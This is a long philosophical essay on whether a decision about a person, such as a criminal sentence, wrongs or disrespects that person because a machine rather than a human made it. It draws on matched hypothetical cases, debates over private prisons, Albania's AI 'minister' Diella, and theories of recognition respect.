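# Does it matter who decides? Human and machine decisions and the respect owed to the person decided about

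## The question and the cases that test it

Judges sentence offenders, officials grant or refuse asylum, banks approve loans and doctors choose treatments. Each decides something about another person, the decision-subject, who has to live with the result. Governments and companies now hand some of this work to software, which has given an ethical question practical importance. If two decisions about a person have the same content, can one of them wrong or disrespect that person because of who or what made it?

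Some lawmakers and courts already act as if it matters who decides. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects for them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that an algorithm's risk score may not be the determining factor when a judge decides whether an offender can safely stay in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq found that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right or clearly justified it.

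### One sentence, four ways of reaching it

Suppose a court has convicted a woman of an offence that carries anything from two to six years in prison, in whole years. She gets four years and a page of written reasons, which cites the right provisions, describes her offence accurately and supports a term of that length. All of this stays fixed. Only the way in which the four years came about varies:

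- (a) The judged sentence. A judge hears the case, weighs it and settles on four years.
- (b) The automated sentence. A system that the legislature adopted by statute takes in the same evidence and arguments and issues the sentence.
- (c) The signed sentence. The same system produces the sentence, and a judge signs it unread.
- (d) The drawn sentence. A clerk draws lots among the five lawful terms, four years comes up, and a program writes a page of reasons to fit.

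These are matched cases: they are alike in facts, outcome and stated reasons, and they differ only in who or what decided.

A defendant sentenced by a judge may have the ordinary complaints that four years is too long or that another judge would have given her three. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, notes that people disagree about whether it is a moral defect for two offenders with indistinguishable cases to get different sentences within the permissible range. He also cites a study of the American asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, so although a human decided each case, the outcome depended heavily on chance.

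The automated sentence is lawful, since the legislature adopted the system, and it is no longer than the judge's. The only point left for the defendant to make is that no person considered her case. The dispute is over whether that gives her a grievance or only describes what happened. The case is hypothetical for most courts. Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, reported in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI cannot and should not, for now, replace judicial decisions.

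Even an enthusiast for automation could share her complaint about the signed sentence, because the judge neglected a duty to read and then pretended to have done it. But suppose the law lets judges sign whatever the system produces, and this judge openly says that he does. He then neglects no duty and hides nothing, and any objection she still has applies equally to the automated sentence. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, in *Strange Loops*, likewise distinguish apparent from actual human involvement, and ask whether the appearance matters in itself. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), doubts that having a human endorse the output and sign the paperwork is enough to protect the dignity of the person concerned, partly because the pressure to go along with the system makes the human unlikely to overrule it often.

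A defendant whose sentence is drawn by lot can complain that nothing about her or her offence picked out four years rather than two or six. Tasioulas points out that the law may leave a range open because the relevant considerations are vague or have no common scale. If that is true of the whole range from two years to six, the judge who chose four had no reason to favour it either. Most lawyers would probably answer that some terms within the range fit a given offence better than others. The drawn sentence is a useful control because it lacks both a human judgment and a reason for the length of the term, while a good automated system lacks only the human judgment. A defendant who minds the draw but not the system seems to care about reasons. If she minds the system as well, she needs a further ground, and the obvious candidate is the absence of a person.

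### What makes a decision automated

No decision would count as automated if the term meant a decision made without any human involvement. Huq gives several reasons. Engineers choose the architecture of a machine-learning system, including the number of layers in a neural network and how they connect. People select and label the training data, and adjust the system in light of the results. Once it is running, other people maintain it and sometimes moderate its output. Every existing system would therefore already satisfy a right to a decision with some human involvement.

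On Huq's account, someone who wants a human decision can sensibly ask only for human judgment "at a particular moment", after the system has classified the particular person. An automated decision is therefore one in which no human exercises judgment on the particular case, although humans designed and adopted the system. In automated sentencing, for example, the legislators who voted for the system and the engineers who built it did their work before the defendant's case arose.

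By this definition the signed sentence is also automated, despite the signature, and so is the drawn one. Huq similarly reads the European rule as requiring "meaningful" human review after the system has run. He adds that the regulation does not settle whether a meaningful review must reconsider the merits from scratch or only check that the system worked as it should. A sentence from a judge who skims the file for half a minute falls somewhere between the judged and the signed sentence, and the definition draws no sharp line between those two.

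The timing problem also arises without computers. A legislature that sets a mandatory four-year term decides the length before it knows the offender, and the judge who imposes the term exercises judgment only about guilt. Anyone who thinks it matters when human judgment occurs therefore has to explain why, and the explanation has to work for ordinary rules as well as software. Huq writes that without such an explanation, the right to a human decision would amount to something like an aesthetic preference. He tests four possible grounds for the right and finds that none supports a general right.

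### The outcome, the procedure and the act

A critic of the woman's sentence might question its outcome, asking whether four years is lawful and whether it fits what she did. Or the critic might question the procedure, which includes a hearing, impartiality, consistency with other cases, reasons and a chance to appeal. But a sentence, at least when a judge passes it, is also an act that one person does to another, and people assess acts in ways that they do not assess results.

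A letter of apology can fail as an apology if the person who did the harm had no part in it, even if its wording is identical to that of a letter that succeeds. A blood test result, however, is just as good when a machine issues it. Much of the dispute about automated decisions is about whether a criminal sentence or a refusal of asylum is more like the apology or the blood test in this respect.

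Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, hold that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties concern both what the decision-maker knows and what the decision-maker does. A decision-maker can breach them even while reaching the right result, so this view concerns the act of deciding rather than its outcome.

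The act is easy to overlook. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* sorts the aims of European law into substantive fairness, which includes accuracy, proportionality and non-discrimination, and procedural fairness, which includes transparency, consistency and human oversight. This is a sensible way to organise legislation, but human oversight could be there to catch errors, to give the defendant a proper hearing, or to make sure somebody actually addresses her, and only the last of these concerns the act.

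The matched cases have the same outcome, but their procedures differ in part, because the judge who signed without reading skipped a step and a random draw includes no hearing. The judge's sentence and the automated one come closest to matching in both outcome and procedure, provided that the system takes the same arguments into account and the defendant has the same right of appeal. If those two still differ morally, the difference must lie in the act of deciding.

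### Deciding better, having value, and wronging someone

People who want a human to decide often make several claims without separating them. One, the instrumental claim, is that humans decide better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend a version of it, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and might never be. Because this claim is about the quality of decisions, evidence can directly support or undermine it. It could be true of sentencing but false of tax assessment, and it could stop being true within a few years.

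The intrinsic claim is that a human decision has value apart from its results. Tasioulas makes this claim for being subject to a decision-maker who can answer for the decision. His evidence is that a litigant who has lost, and who thinks the judge got the law wrong, can still value that the judge considered the law and took responsibility for the ruling. He also compares this to choosing a life partner, where people have reason to reach their own decision even when a parent or a data analyst would choose better. The analogy shows that how someone reaches a decision can matter, but it helps less with the defendant. She does not choose her own sentence in any of the four cases, so the question is only who chooses it for her.

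A stronger claim is that a non-human decision wrongs the person it is about. Susienka makes this claim about high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, such as judges and doctors. She argues that leaving these decisions to AI denies that person recognition respect (the respect due to someone simply as a person), even if human experts agree that every decision was correct. This does not follow from the claim that human decisions have intrinsic value. A patient may value having a doctor who grew up in her village for its own sake, without having a right to such a doctor. If the hospital sends someone else, she has missed something good, but nobody has wronged her. An argument that a non-human decision wrongs someone therefore has to show that the person was owed a human one.

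Even a successful argument of that sort would leave open what courts should do, because it might establish only a pro tanto reason, a genuine reason that others can outweigh. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but still owes the friend a call and an apology because the promise counted. Susienka and Tasioulas both treat the loss they describe in this way. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and Tasioulas says that how much the value of an answerable judge weighs against better results is a separate question. The reasons on the other side can be strong. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A reason against automation can still be genuine when such considerations outweigh it, but its existence alone doesn't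 show that automation is wrong on balance.

Real examples rarely help us assess the intrinsic claim or the wronging claim, because too much varies at once. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was corrected only when one conscientious person looked into it. The story is a good argument for having someone check the output, but because the machine was wrong and the human was right, it can't show whether Taylor would have had a complaint against a correct refusal. The opposite happened in Flint, Michigan. In 2018 the city gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and, under pressure from residents, went back to human decisions, which found far fewer of them. The human choice looks bad in this case, but again because of its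 results. An objection to the machine has to rest on something other than results only when the results are equal.

Matched cases have weaknesses of their own. Someone who feels uneasy about the automated sentence may be reacting to long experience of systems that make mistakes, even when told that this one makes none. A difference that shows up when everything else is equal may also be too small to matter when other things differ.

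### The two main positions

On one view, a person is entitled to have another person decide, at least when the stakes are high. A criminal sentence is a community's judgment on one of its members, and for the community to pass it, someone has to look at her case, understand what four years in prison would be like for her, and answer for the result. A system can arrive at the right prison term without anyone doing this. Tasioulas emphasizes an official who can take responsibility, and Susienka a fellow human being who feels how serious the decision is. Neither argument requires machines to be inaccurate or judges to be wise.

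On the other view, people owe one another a good outcome and a fair procedure, and it doesn't matter who or what provides them. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas quotes, holds that "what matters is the result, not the process", and would accept an AI judge whose opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* likewise recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want from such systems may be impossible to extract. *AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) attributes most objections to anthropocentric assumptions rather than to evidence about the quality of decisions. Others who share this view value fair procedure for its own sake and think a machine can follow one. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further, arguing that replacing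 officials' discretion with automated systems can make people freer and more equal, because it leaves fewer of them under the power of others. They think sentencing by a judge, in which one official chooses how many years another person will lose, most needs a defence.

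## Standing: decisions that only some can make

People cared about who makes a decision long before software could make one. A referee can send a footballer off the pitch, but a spectator can't, even one who had a better view of the foul. The referee has standing, which is the entitlement to make a certain decision about a certain person. If sentencing also requires standing, the defendant with the automated sentence may after all be able to complain that the software had no standing to give her four years.

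### The same act from the wrong person

Suppose a man breaks his neighbour's window, and a passer-by knocks on her door and apologises for it. She may appreciate the sympathy, but nobody has yet apologised to her, because the passer-by did nothing wrong and doesn't speak for the man who did. The man could send his brother with an apology, though, and governments do something similar. In *Judgment, Communication, and Coercion*, Thorburn mentions the many apologies the government of Canada has issued, and sees nothing wrong with hiring an advertising firm to deliver one, as long as the government authorised it.

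Forgiveness is harder to delegate. If a stranger forgives a man for breaking his neighbour's window, the man may feel as relieved as if the neighbour had forgiven him, but she can still resent him. She can send someone to tell him that she forgives him, but only she can decide whether to forgive him.

The power to pardon comes from holding a legal office, not from having had a part in the original wrong. A guard who secretly lets a prisoner out frees him from prison just as a presidential pardon would, but leaves him a fugitive. Similarly, a journalist who studies the evidence in a criminal case may reach a sounder conclusion than the jury did, but she has no authority to convict anyone.

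Someone without the standing to punish can still produce almost all the effects of punishment. A vigilante who holds a burglar in decent conditions for exactly the term a court would have imposed is kidnapping him, even though the burglar loses the same years of his life.

A statute could cancel the neighbour's claim for the cost of the glass, but it could not let a minister forgive the man on her behalf. The power to pardon, convict or punish comes from law, and a legislature can move it from one office to another. Sentencing is one of these legal powers, which seems to help the case for automating it, but the law may not be free to give such powers to just anyone. In a footnote to *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions*, the legal scholar Alon Harel (2008) imagines a community that lets the closest neighbours punish children because loving parents are too lenient. He suspects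 that many people would find this preposterous, and not only because they doubt that neighbours would be fairer.

### Punishment in the public's name

The debate over private prisons offers a close precedent, because a company and a government could hold a prisoner in identical conditions. In 2009 the Israeli Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a private prison. According to Medina's *Constitutional Limits to Privatization*, all eight judges in the majority held that inmates have a right not to be coerced by a private company's employees. Alexander Volokh (2026) explains in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* that American courts give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other inmates and otherwise care little about who runs the prison.

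Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that it does matter who runs the prison, whatever the conditions inside. They made the case in *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), which *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published in 2013, and developed it in later books. It has five premises:

1. Punishment is more than locking people up or taking their money. It condemns what they did.
2. This condemnation has to come from the right party, and for crimes that party is the state.
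3. A state can act only through individuals. What an individual does counts as the state's act only if she defers to the state's judgment about how to do it, instead of following her own.
4. Instructions always leave something open, so she needs a way to defer on points that nobody has settled. She can do so only as a member of a group of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and whose practice politicians can redirect at any time.
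5. Private contractors don't belong to such a group. Where the contract is silent, they use their own judgment.

It follows that a private prison can do everything the court ordered without carrying out the court's order. Dorfman and Harel write that such "conformity cannot count as an execution of the order of the state". A private party deprives the prisoner of his liberty, and the state has not punished him.

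They apply similar reasoning to laws. They think statutory and constitutional protections of the same right differ in meaning even when the wording is identical, because the statute makes the right depend on what the majority thinks. Volokh reports that, on their view, having the wrong kind of protection for a right injures a person's dignity. The defendant with the automated sentence needs a similar claim, that a person can be wronged even when the content is identical.

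The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, in *The Privatized State* (2020), objects that the argument offers nothing to people who think punishment exists to reform offenders or to give them what they deserve. Thorburn also doubts that only the state can condemn. Private citizens judge offenders and tell them so, but they may not express their judgment by locking someone up. He concludes that punishment requires the state because it takes away liberty, not because it conveys a message. If he is right, a sentence would require standing even if it conveyed no message, because it determines how much liberty someone loses.

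The requirement of deference has problems too. Volokh compares it to buying a present. If someone asks a friend detailed questions about her tastes and then honestly tries to choose what she would choose, she still hasn't chosen the present herself. If deference can't make one person's choice count as another's, he thinks, it is even less likely to make an official's choice count as the choice of millions of people who disagree. Dorfman and Harel save the theory by weakening it, replying that an authority only has to be representative enough.

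Juries are another problem, because jurors apply their own views of what is reasonable, and a politician who tried to redirect them would commit a crime. Dorfman and Harel also accept independent election committees, which politicians can't direct, because they think a public may decide that this serves its interests best. Volokh finds no clear limit to this exception. A legislature could give the same reason for hiring a contractor or adopting a sentencing system.

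A government could write a contract that obliges a company to obey officials in every detail. Dorfman and Harel concede that the company's employees could then count as public officials, although they call the case "fantastic". So they object to a way of organising the work that private companies usually use and some public agencies might use too.

Some of the unease about private prisons may be about consequences rather than standing. The legal philosopher John Gardner, whom Jotwell quotes, thought that comparing public and private providers one service at a time was too narrow, because privatisation also moves political power to large corporations. That worry would apply equally to a government that bought its sentencing software from such a corporation.

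### Cordelli's four conditions

Cordelli's own argument covers more than punishment and war. Following Immanuel Kant, she holds that no private person can settle another's rights and duties just by deciding them, because that would subject one person to another's will. Only a public that includes both people can settle them. An official who uses discretion to decide what someone is entitled to, as in many welfare cases, must therefore act in everyone's name.

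On her account, which Volokh quotes, an agent does something in another party's name only if four conditions hold:

- the party validly authorised the agent to do it;
- the agent does it intentionally;
- the agent doesn't act for reasons that the role excludes;
- the act falls within what the party authorised, on a reasonable reading of the authorisation or by later approval.

Cordelli's main example is WorkOpts, a firm that delivered welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 recipients a year and place at least 10 per cent of them in jobs, while its parent company demanded a profit of 8 per cent. Caseworkers ended up with far less time for each recipient. Cordelli accepts that the firm met its contracts on paper, but she denies that its managers provided welfare in the government's name, because they made decisions with a view to profit, which isn't a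 reason a public official may act on.

Public agencies have their own budgets and cultures, and their officials, too, may be thinking about something other than the public interest. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by bureaucracies faces similar problems of legitimacy. Cordelli answers that a properly designed public office trains and rewards people to act for public purposes, while a firm in a competitive market pulls them away from this. That seems true of many firms, but it is partly a claim about how organisations tend to behave, and a non-profit contractor run by former civil servants might be an exception.

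### From contractors to machines

Neither argument applies to machines as easily as it may seem to. Harel originally objected that a private punisher acts on her own judgment of what is right, not the state's. *Outsourcing Violence?* likewise treats private prison companies as acting on their own judgments about whether a punishment is just. A sentencing system has no shareholders, and it need not contain views about punishment that compete with the state's. Its developers might build in their own views, but a legislature could inspect and change the system more easily than it could change the minds of a thousand prison guards. If openness to political direction were all that mattered, a machine might do better than many civil servants.

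Dorfman and Harel (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*. They argue that a decision counts as the public's own only if it is transparent and people can participate in it and challenge it. They hold that AI algorithms often fail these conditions, for structural rather than temporary reasons. *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* (2024) also denies that AI algorithms make decisions in the name of citizens.

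Showing that algorithms "often" fail the conditions doesn't support an objection to all of them, since some may meet the conditions or could be made to. Juries are again a problem for the argument, because they deliberate in secret and in many countries give no reasons. A defender could reply that citizens participate in a jury's decision by sitting on it, which is true and which no sentencing algorithm can match. But citizens don't participate in this way when a judge sentences alone, so the reply would count against those sentences too.

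Cordelli's conditions give a clearer result. A statute could authorise a sentencing system and fix the range of terms it could impose, and the system would have no profit motive of its own. But the conditions also require the agent to act intentionally, and a system that intends nothing can't act in anyone's name, however good its sentences are. Such a system would fail because it didn't act for reasons at all, unlike WorkOpts, whose managers acted for the wrong ones. People disagree about whether any current system has intentions, so this result is less secure than it looks, and a system with intentions would still need the right ones.

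### Could a legislature give a machine standing?

The examples so far show that not just anyone can punish or pardon, but they don't show that only a human can. The passer-by, the guard, the journalist, the vigilante and the employees of a private prison are all human, but they lack the necessary office or connection to the wrong that was done.

Legislatures also give standing to jurors with no legal training, to boards and commissions, and sometimes to judges from outside the political community. Litigants can confer it themselves by consenting to an arbitrator, perhaps even a machine. So a legislature could probably make a machine's output a legally valid sentence by statute, unless its constitution forbade this.

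Whether the machine would have moral standing is a separate question. Suppose a legislature auctioned the power to sentence, and the highest bidder gave the woman four years. The sentence might be lawful, and no longer than a judge would have given, but she could reasonably object that nobody should be able to buy that power over her. The Israeli case is similar, because the legislature had authorised the private prison and the court held that this wasn't enough. So there are conditions on who can hold standing that a statute can't remove just by naming someone.

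The disagreement about machines is about what these conditions are. The bidder has no claim to the office except money, and the Israeli court objected to the prison company's economic motives. Neither objection obviously applies to a machine. Anyone who wants to exclude machines has to identify something that a sentencer needs and a machine lacks, such as the ability to take responsibility, and explain why the defendant is owed it. Adding "human" to the list of conditions would assume the answer. Harel claims that only the state can justly punish under normal conditions, but allows that a radical change in the state or in other agents could make it possible for others to do so.

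### Representatives and tools

A defender of human decisions might say that machines lack the ability to act on someone else's reasons. An ambassador who speaks for her country has to understand what it wants and treat that as her reason for what she says. A parrot that had learned the same speech wouldn't represent anybody. On this view, if a criminal sentence is something the public does to an offender, someone has to choose it for the public's reasons.

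But not everything used to carry out a public decision has to represent the public. An electronic lock keeps a prisoner in his cell without deferring to anyone, and the state still imprisons him. In December 1969 American officials drew birth dates from a glass jar to set the order in which young men would be called up for the Vietnam War. The order had no reasons behind it, yet each call-up was plainly an act of the government. A legislature that adopted a sentencing system could say that it had used a tool in the same way and the sentences were its own.

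This works well for the lock, because a court has already decided on prison and the lock only carries out the decision. It also works for the draft lottery, because the government had a public reason to use chance, to spread the risk evenly, and being called up implied nothing about the man himself. But this woman's sentence implies that her offence deserves four years. If the legislature had adopted a formula that its members could read, it might fairly claim to have made that judgment in advance, as it does when it sets a mandatory term. The claim is weaker for a machine-learning system whose sentences nobody could have listed beforehand. The legislature has then approved a method of choosing sentences, but it is doubtful that anyone has judged that her offence deserves this one. Legislatures also approve a method when they set up juries, but jurors form a view of the case in front of them.

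### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, which also reported that the government had given no details of human oversight. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on a government website and then appeared before parliament as an avatar in traditional dress.

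Diella, Albania's virtual minister, had a more modest legal position than its title suggested. The presidential decree on the new government made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running it. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, which means they must be adult citizens. *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, an article in MIR Online, reports that the opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional", and that the government would not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella.

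The system seems to have done less since then than Rama first promised. In January 2026 the journalist Katerina Sula, in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called it a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, Delina Ibrahimaj, the human minister for the economy and innovation, said bringing AI into procurement was a goal for the autumn of the following year, so AI was apparently not yet running tenders when she spoke. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that, contrary to the original plan, people will be able to check the process manually, because losing bidders will want to see every page themselves.

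If officials choose the winners and Rama is responsible for the system, then Diella is a tool with a minister's title, and a company that loses a tender can't complain that a machine without standing rejected it. If Diella did choose the winners, the company would have a constitutional objection. Parliament could remove that objection by amending the constitution, but that wouldn't settle whether the company was owed a human decision. Procurement is also an easier case for automation than sentencing. Rejecting a bid to build a road doesn't condemn anyone, so Dorfman and Harel's argument about punishment doesn't apply to it. Cordelli's argument might apply if awarding the contract involves discretion over what people are entitled to.

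## Recognition respect: whether it takes a person to recognise a person

Respect may be something a sentencer needs and a machine lacks. A court owes the woman in the matched cases respect even as it sends her to prison, and a machine may seem unable to give it. Whether it can depends on what respect is, and people use the word in at least two senses.

### Darwall's distinction

People say that everyone deserves respect just for being a person, but they also say that some people earn respect and others lose it. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall addressed this puzzle by distinguishing two attitudes that are both called respect.

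Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone's character, or of how she conducts herself in some pursuit. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the example of a skilled tennis player who breaks the sport's code of conduct. She may lose respect as a player even though she is as skilled as ever.

Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact its proper weight in deciding what to do. A surgeon may think a patient foolish to refuse an operation and still leave him alone, because she gives full weight to his right to decide. A boxer can also respect an opponent's right hook in this sense, but moral philosophers are mostly interested in the recognition respect that everyone deserves as a person. Nobody has to earn it, and on many accounts nobody can lose it, even by committing a terrible crime. So however badly the judge thinks of what the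 woman did, he owes her as much of it as he owes anyone. Punishing her may even be a way of respecting her, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), because it treats her as responsible for her actions.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka argues that machines can't give this respect when the stakes are high. Her argument has four steps:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions about others to whom they already have duties, as judges and doctors do, owe them recognition respect.
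2. In such a decision, recognition respect requires someone who grasps what the decision means for this particular person's life and takes it on as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. AI systems can't bear the moral weight of a decision.
4. So when an AI system makes the decision, the person doesn't get something she was owed, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka argues that a judge already has a duty to the defendant, and fails in that duty if she reads out a system's sentence without making it her own. This objection is different from the worry that nobody will be to blame when a machine makes a mistake. Susienka also considers the reply that AI courts would at least treat everyone equally. She answers that they would treat everyone the same without recognising anyone as a moral equal.

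She also claims that people who hand over such decisions diminish themselves. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy depends on citizens feeling an "effective responsibility" for their society. Someone who has to apply a law to an actual person also has to consider whether it is a good law. Jurors who decide it is not occasionally acquit a person they believe to be guilty. If machines apply the law, fewer people will have to consider whether it is good, and Susienka fears that citizens' moral capacities and their faith in one another will weaken.

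Much of this is a prediction. It may be true of judges, but most citizens have never sentenced anyone, and judges who pass fewer sentences might spend more time thinking about whether the law is any good. Even if the prediction is right, the loss falls on the judges and the public. The woman whose sentence was automated might regret that loss as a citizen, but she needs the four-step argument to have a special complaint as the person sentenced.

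### Why the stakes matter

Hardly anyone would deny that judges owe defendants recognition respect. But a driver with a parking ticket is just as much a person as a defendant facing prison, so both are owed respect, and the stakes at most change what it takes to show it. Applying a fair rule fairly may be enough for a parking fine, while sending someone to prison calls for more. That is plausible, but it means that the argument that a person must decide depends almost entirely on the claim about what respect requires.

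Susienka's emphasis on existing duties raises a different difficulty, because if a legislature abolishes sentencing judges, no judge owes the woman a decision. Susienka could answer that the duty wasn't only the judge's, since she also counts the duties that citizens have to one another. Perhaps a community can't end its duty to defendants by dismissing its judges, just as a hospital doesn't end its duty to patients by dismissing its doctors.

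### Three human decision-makers

Bearing the moral weight of a decision sounds partly like a feeling. Susienka writes that making a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". But suppose a judge is unmoved by a case. He still reads every page, listens to the woman he is sentencing, knows what four years in prison will do to her, and chooses the right sentence because he thinks she is entitled to it.

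Another judge is close to tears over every defendant, but she unknowingly sentences immigrants to an extra year. An immigrant has a much clearer complaint of disrespect against her than against the cold judge, because she gives his standing as an equal less weight than other people's, and her compassion doesn't make up for that. Susienka herself allows that someone who has suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't argue for stopping him.

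If compassion isn't enough for respect, it may not be necessary either. An asylum official who lay awake over her first few files may feel nothing by the thousandth, though she reads it just as carefully. If respect required feeling, she would have wronged the thousandth applicant but not the first, only because of their places in the queue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that people can't be morally obliged to feel an emotion, so the respect they owe everyone can't be an emotion.

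The official's numbness may be a bad sign, since people who stop feeling often stop reading carefully too. Susienka could also fairly call it a loss to the official herself. But as long as the official understands what a refusal would mean for the applicant and makes the decision her own, it is hard to say what he could complain about. Susienka's second premise is therefore more convincing if it requires only understanding and ownership, not feeling.

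### Giving a person's status its proper weight

Under Darwall's 1977 definition, someone respects a person by giving her status its proper weight and acting within the limits it sets. The definition mentions neither feeling nor ownership. A good sentencing system may seem to respect the woman it sentences in this way. It doesn't add a year to her term to frighten other people, and it counts her evidence as fully as anyone else's. If giving weight to a fact just means the fact affects the result as it should, the system satisfies the definition.

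But Darwall was describing someone who deliberates. A thermostat responds to temperature exactly as it should, and nobody thinks it deliberates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who respects as typically a conscious, rational being who is accountable for failing to respect. It adds that respectful behaviour expresses respect only if it comes from acknowledging that the other person rightly calls for it. A teenager who is polite to a friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car doesn't respect them. The cold judge passes this test, since he keeps within the limits because of what he owes the woman. A sceptic about machines will say that the system only produces the sentence that respect would have produced, which raises the wider question of whether machines can make moral judgments.

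A defender of automation could concede this but argue that the respect comes from the people who created the system. Everyone has the same status as a person, so legislators can give it weight before they know who the defendants will be, as they do when they cap prison terms or forbid judges to consider race. If the legislators and engineers thought hard about what defendants are entitled to and built the system accordingly, then people gave the woman's status its proper weight in advance.

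Susienka wants more than recognition of a status that everyone shares. She thinks the woman deserves attention as an individual, at what may be one of the lowest points in her life. This is closer to what the philosopher Robin Dillon calls care respect, which includes recognising people as the individuals they are and responding to their needs. So the second premise doesn't follow from Darwall's definition alone, and Susienka has to defend the added requirement.

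She might say that a person has her own point of view, which nobody can take into account until she has expressed it. That is a good reply to legislators who think they have done all the recognising in advance. It works less clearly against the automated sentence, because the system takes in what the woman says, and the two sides will disagree about whether that counts as considering it.

Darwall later changed his emphasis. The philosopher Robert Stern, in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, credits Darwall's 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* with drawing attention to the "second-personal" character of ethics. Roughly, respecting someone includes recognising her authority to make demands and to hold others to account. On this later view, the trouble with a machine is that the woman can't hold it to account, even if it weighs her status perfectly.

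### Respect as a way of treating someone

Perhaps people owe one another only respectful conduct. In *Rethinking Respect*, Lingle defines respectful treatment as acting as one would if one had a particular attitude of respect, whether or not one has it. A tired parent can similarly treat a child with love at a moment when she doesn't feel any. The attitude of respect, for Lingle, is an inclination to see things from another person's point of view because one values that point of view. Acting as if one had it means following principles that could be justified to each person. Lingle doubts that there is a general duty to have the attitude, because people may not be able to have it just by deciding to.

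Lingle's account plausibly implies that choosing the woman's sentence by lot disrespects her. Although the draw stays within the lawful range, someone who took her point of view seriously wouldn't let it decide how many years she spends in prison. She can't make the same complaint about the automated sentence if the system really did base the term on her case. So if people owe one another only respectful treatment, a machine may be able to provide it.

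The account doesn't quite settle the matter, though, because it leaves open whether the woman could reasonably insist on the principle that only people may sentence people, which is the original question again. If she could, an automated sentence would break a principle that others owe it to her to follow, and so it wouldn't be respectful treatment.

Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, likewise holds that some kinds of treatment are inconsistent with respecting people as agents. If recognition consists in social relations, a community might recognise the woman by letting her vote on its sentencing laws, speak at her trial, and appeal, even if nobody is moved by her file. Someone would still have to show whether giving her a human sentencer is also a way of recognising her.

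### Failing to show respect and showing disrespect

Disrespecting someone is worse than failing to show her respect. The failure is an omission, and it wrongs her only if another person owed her the respect. A man who lets his phone send his mother an automatic birthday greeting has failed to do something for her, but the phone hasn't insulted her. A judge who yawns through a woman's statement, or cuts her off to get to lunch, disrespects her by treating her as though she hardly counts.

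Susienka's four steps lead only to the conclusion that an automated sentence lacks respect. She also says that such sentences degrade people, meaning that they signal a failure to take someone's dignity seriously. That claim about disrespect needs its own defence.

A system without attitudes can't despise anyone. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, quoted in Dall'Agnol's *Respect in Kant's Tugendlehre* (2017), observed that people speak of respect as something an action can show, not as a property it can have. If disrespect works the same way, a disrespectful act has to show somebody's disrespect, and the system has none to show.

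*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) takes a more generous view of what artefacts can do. It argues that voice assistants and similar systems take enough part in social life for people to see them as respectful or disrespectful. It compares these systems to Robert Moses's low bridges, which in Langdon Winner's account kept buses out of parts of the city and so reserved those parts for people rich enough to own cars. Historians have questioned the story. Even if it is true, the insult seems to come from the planner, since bridges built low because of a surveyor's mistake would have inconvenienced the same passengers without insulting them.

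Laws and institutions are a better comparison. They have no attitudes of their own, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can express disrespect, and slavery plainly did. What they express depends largely on the people who make and maintain them. If a legislature automated sentencing because judges had been giving black defendants longer terms, the change would express concern for those defendants as equals. If it kept human judges for company directors but automated sentencing for shoplifters, the shoplifters could reasonably feel insulted. Automating sentencing for both groups would remove that particular insult.

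The meaning of an act also depends on convention. Burning a flag can be an insult, but it is also a respectful way to dispose of a worn-out one. Where a personal hearing is the usual sign that the state takes someone seriously, a defendant may reasonably resent losing it, whatever the legislature intended. If the convention changes, her great-grandchildren might not mind. This kind of objection can be serious while the convention lasts, but Susienka needs one that doesn't depend on convention.

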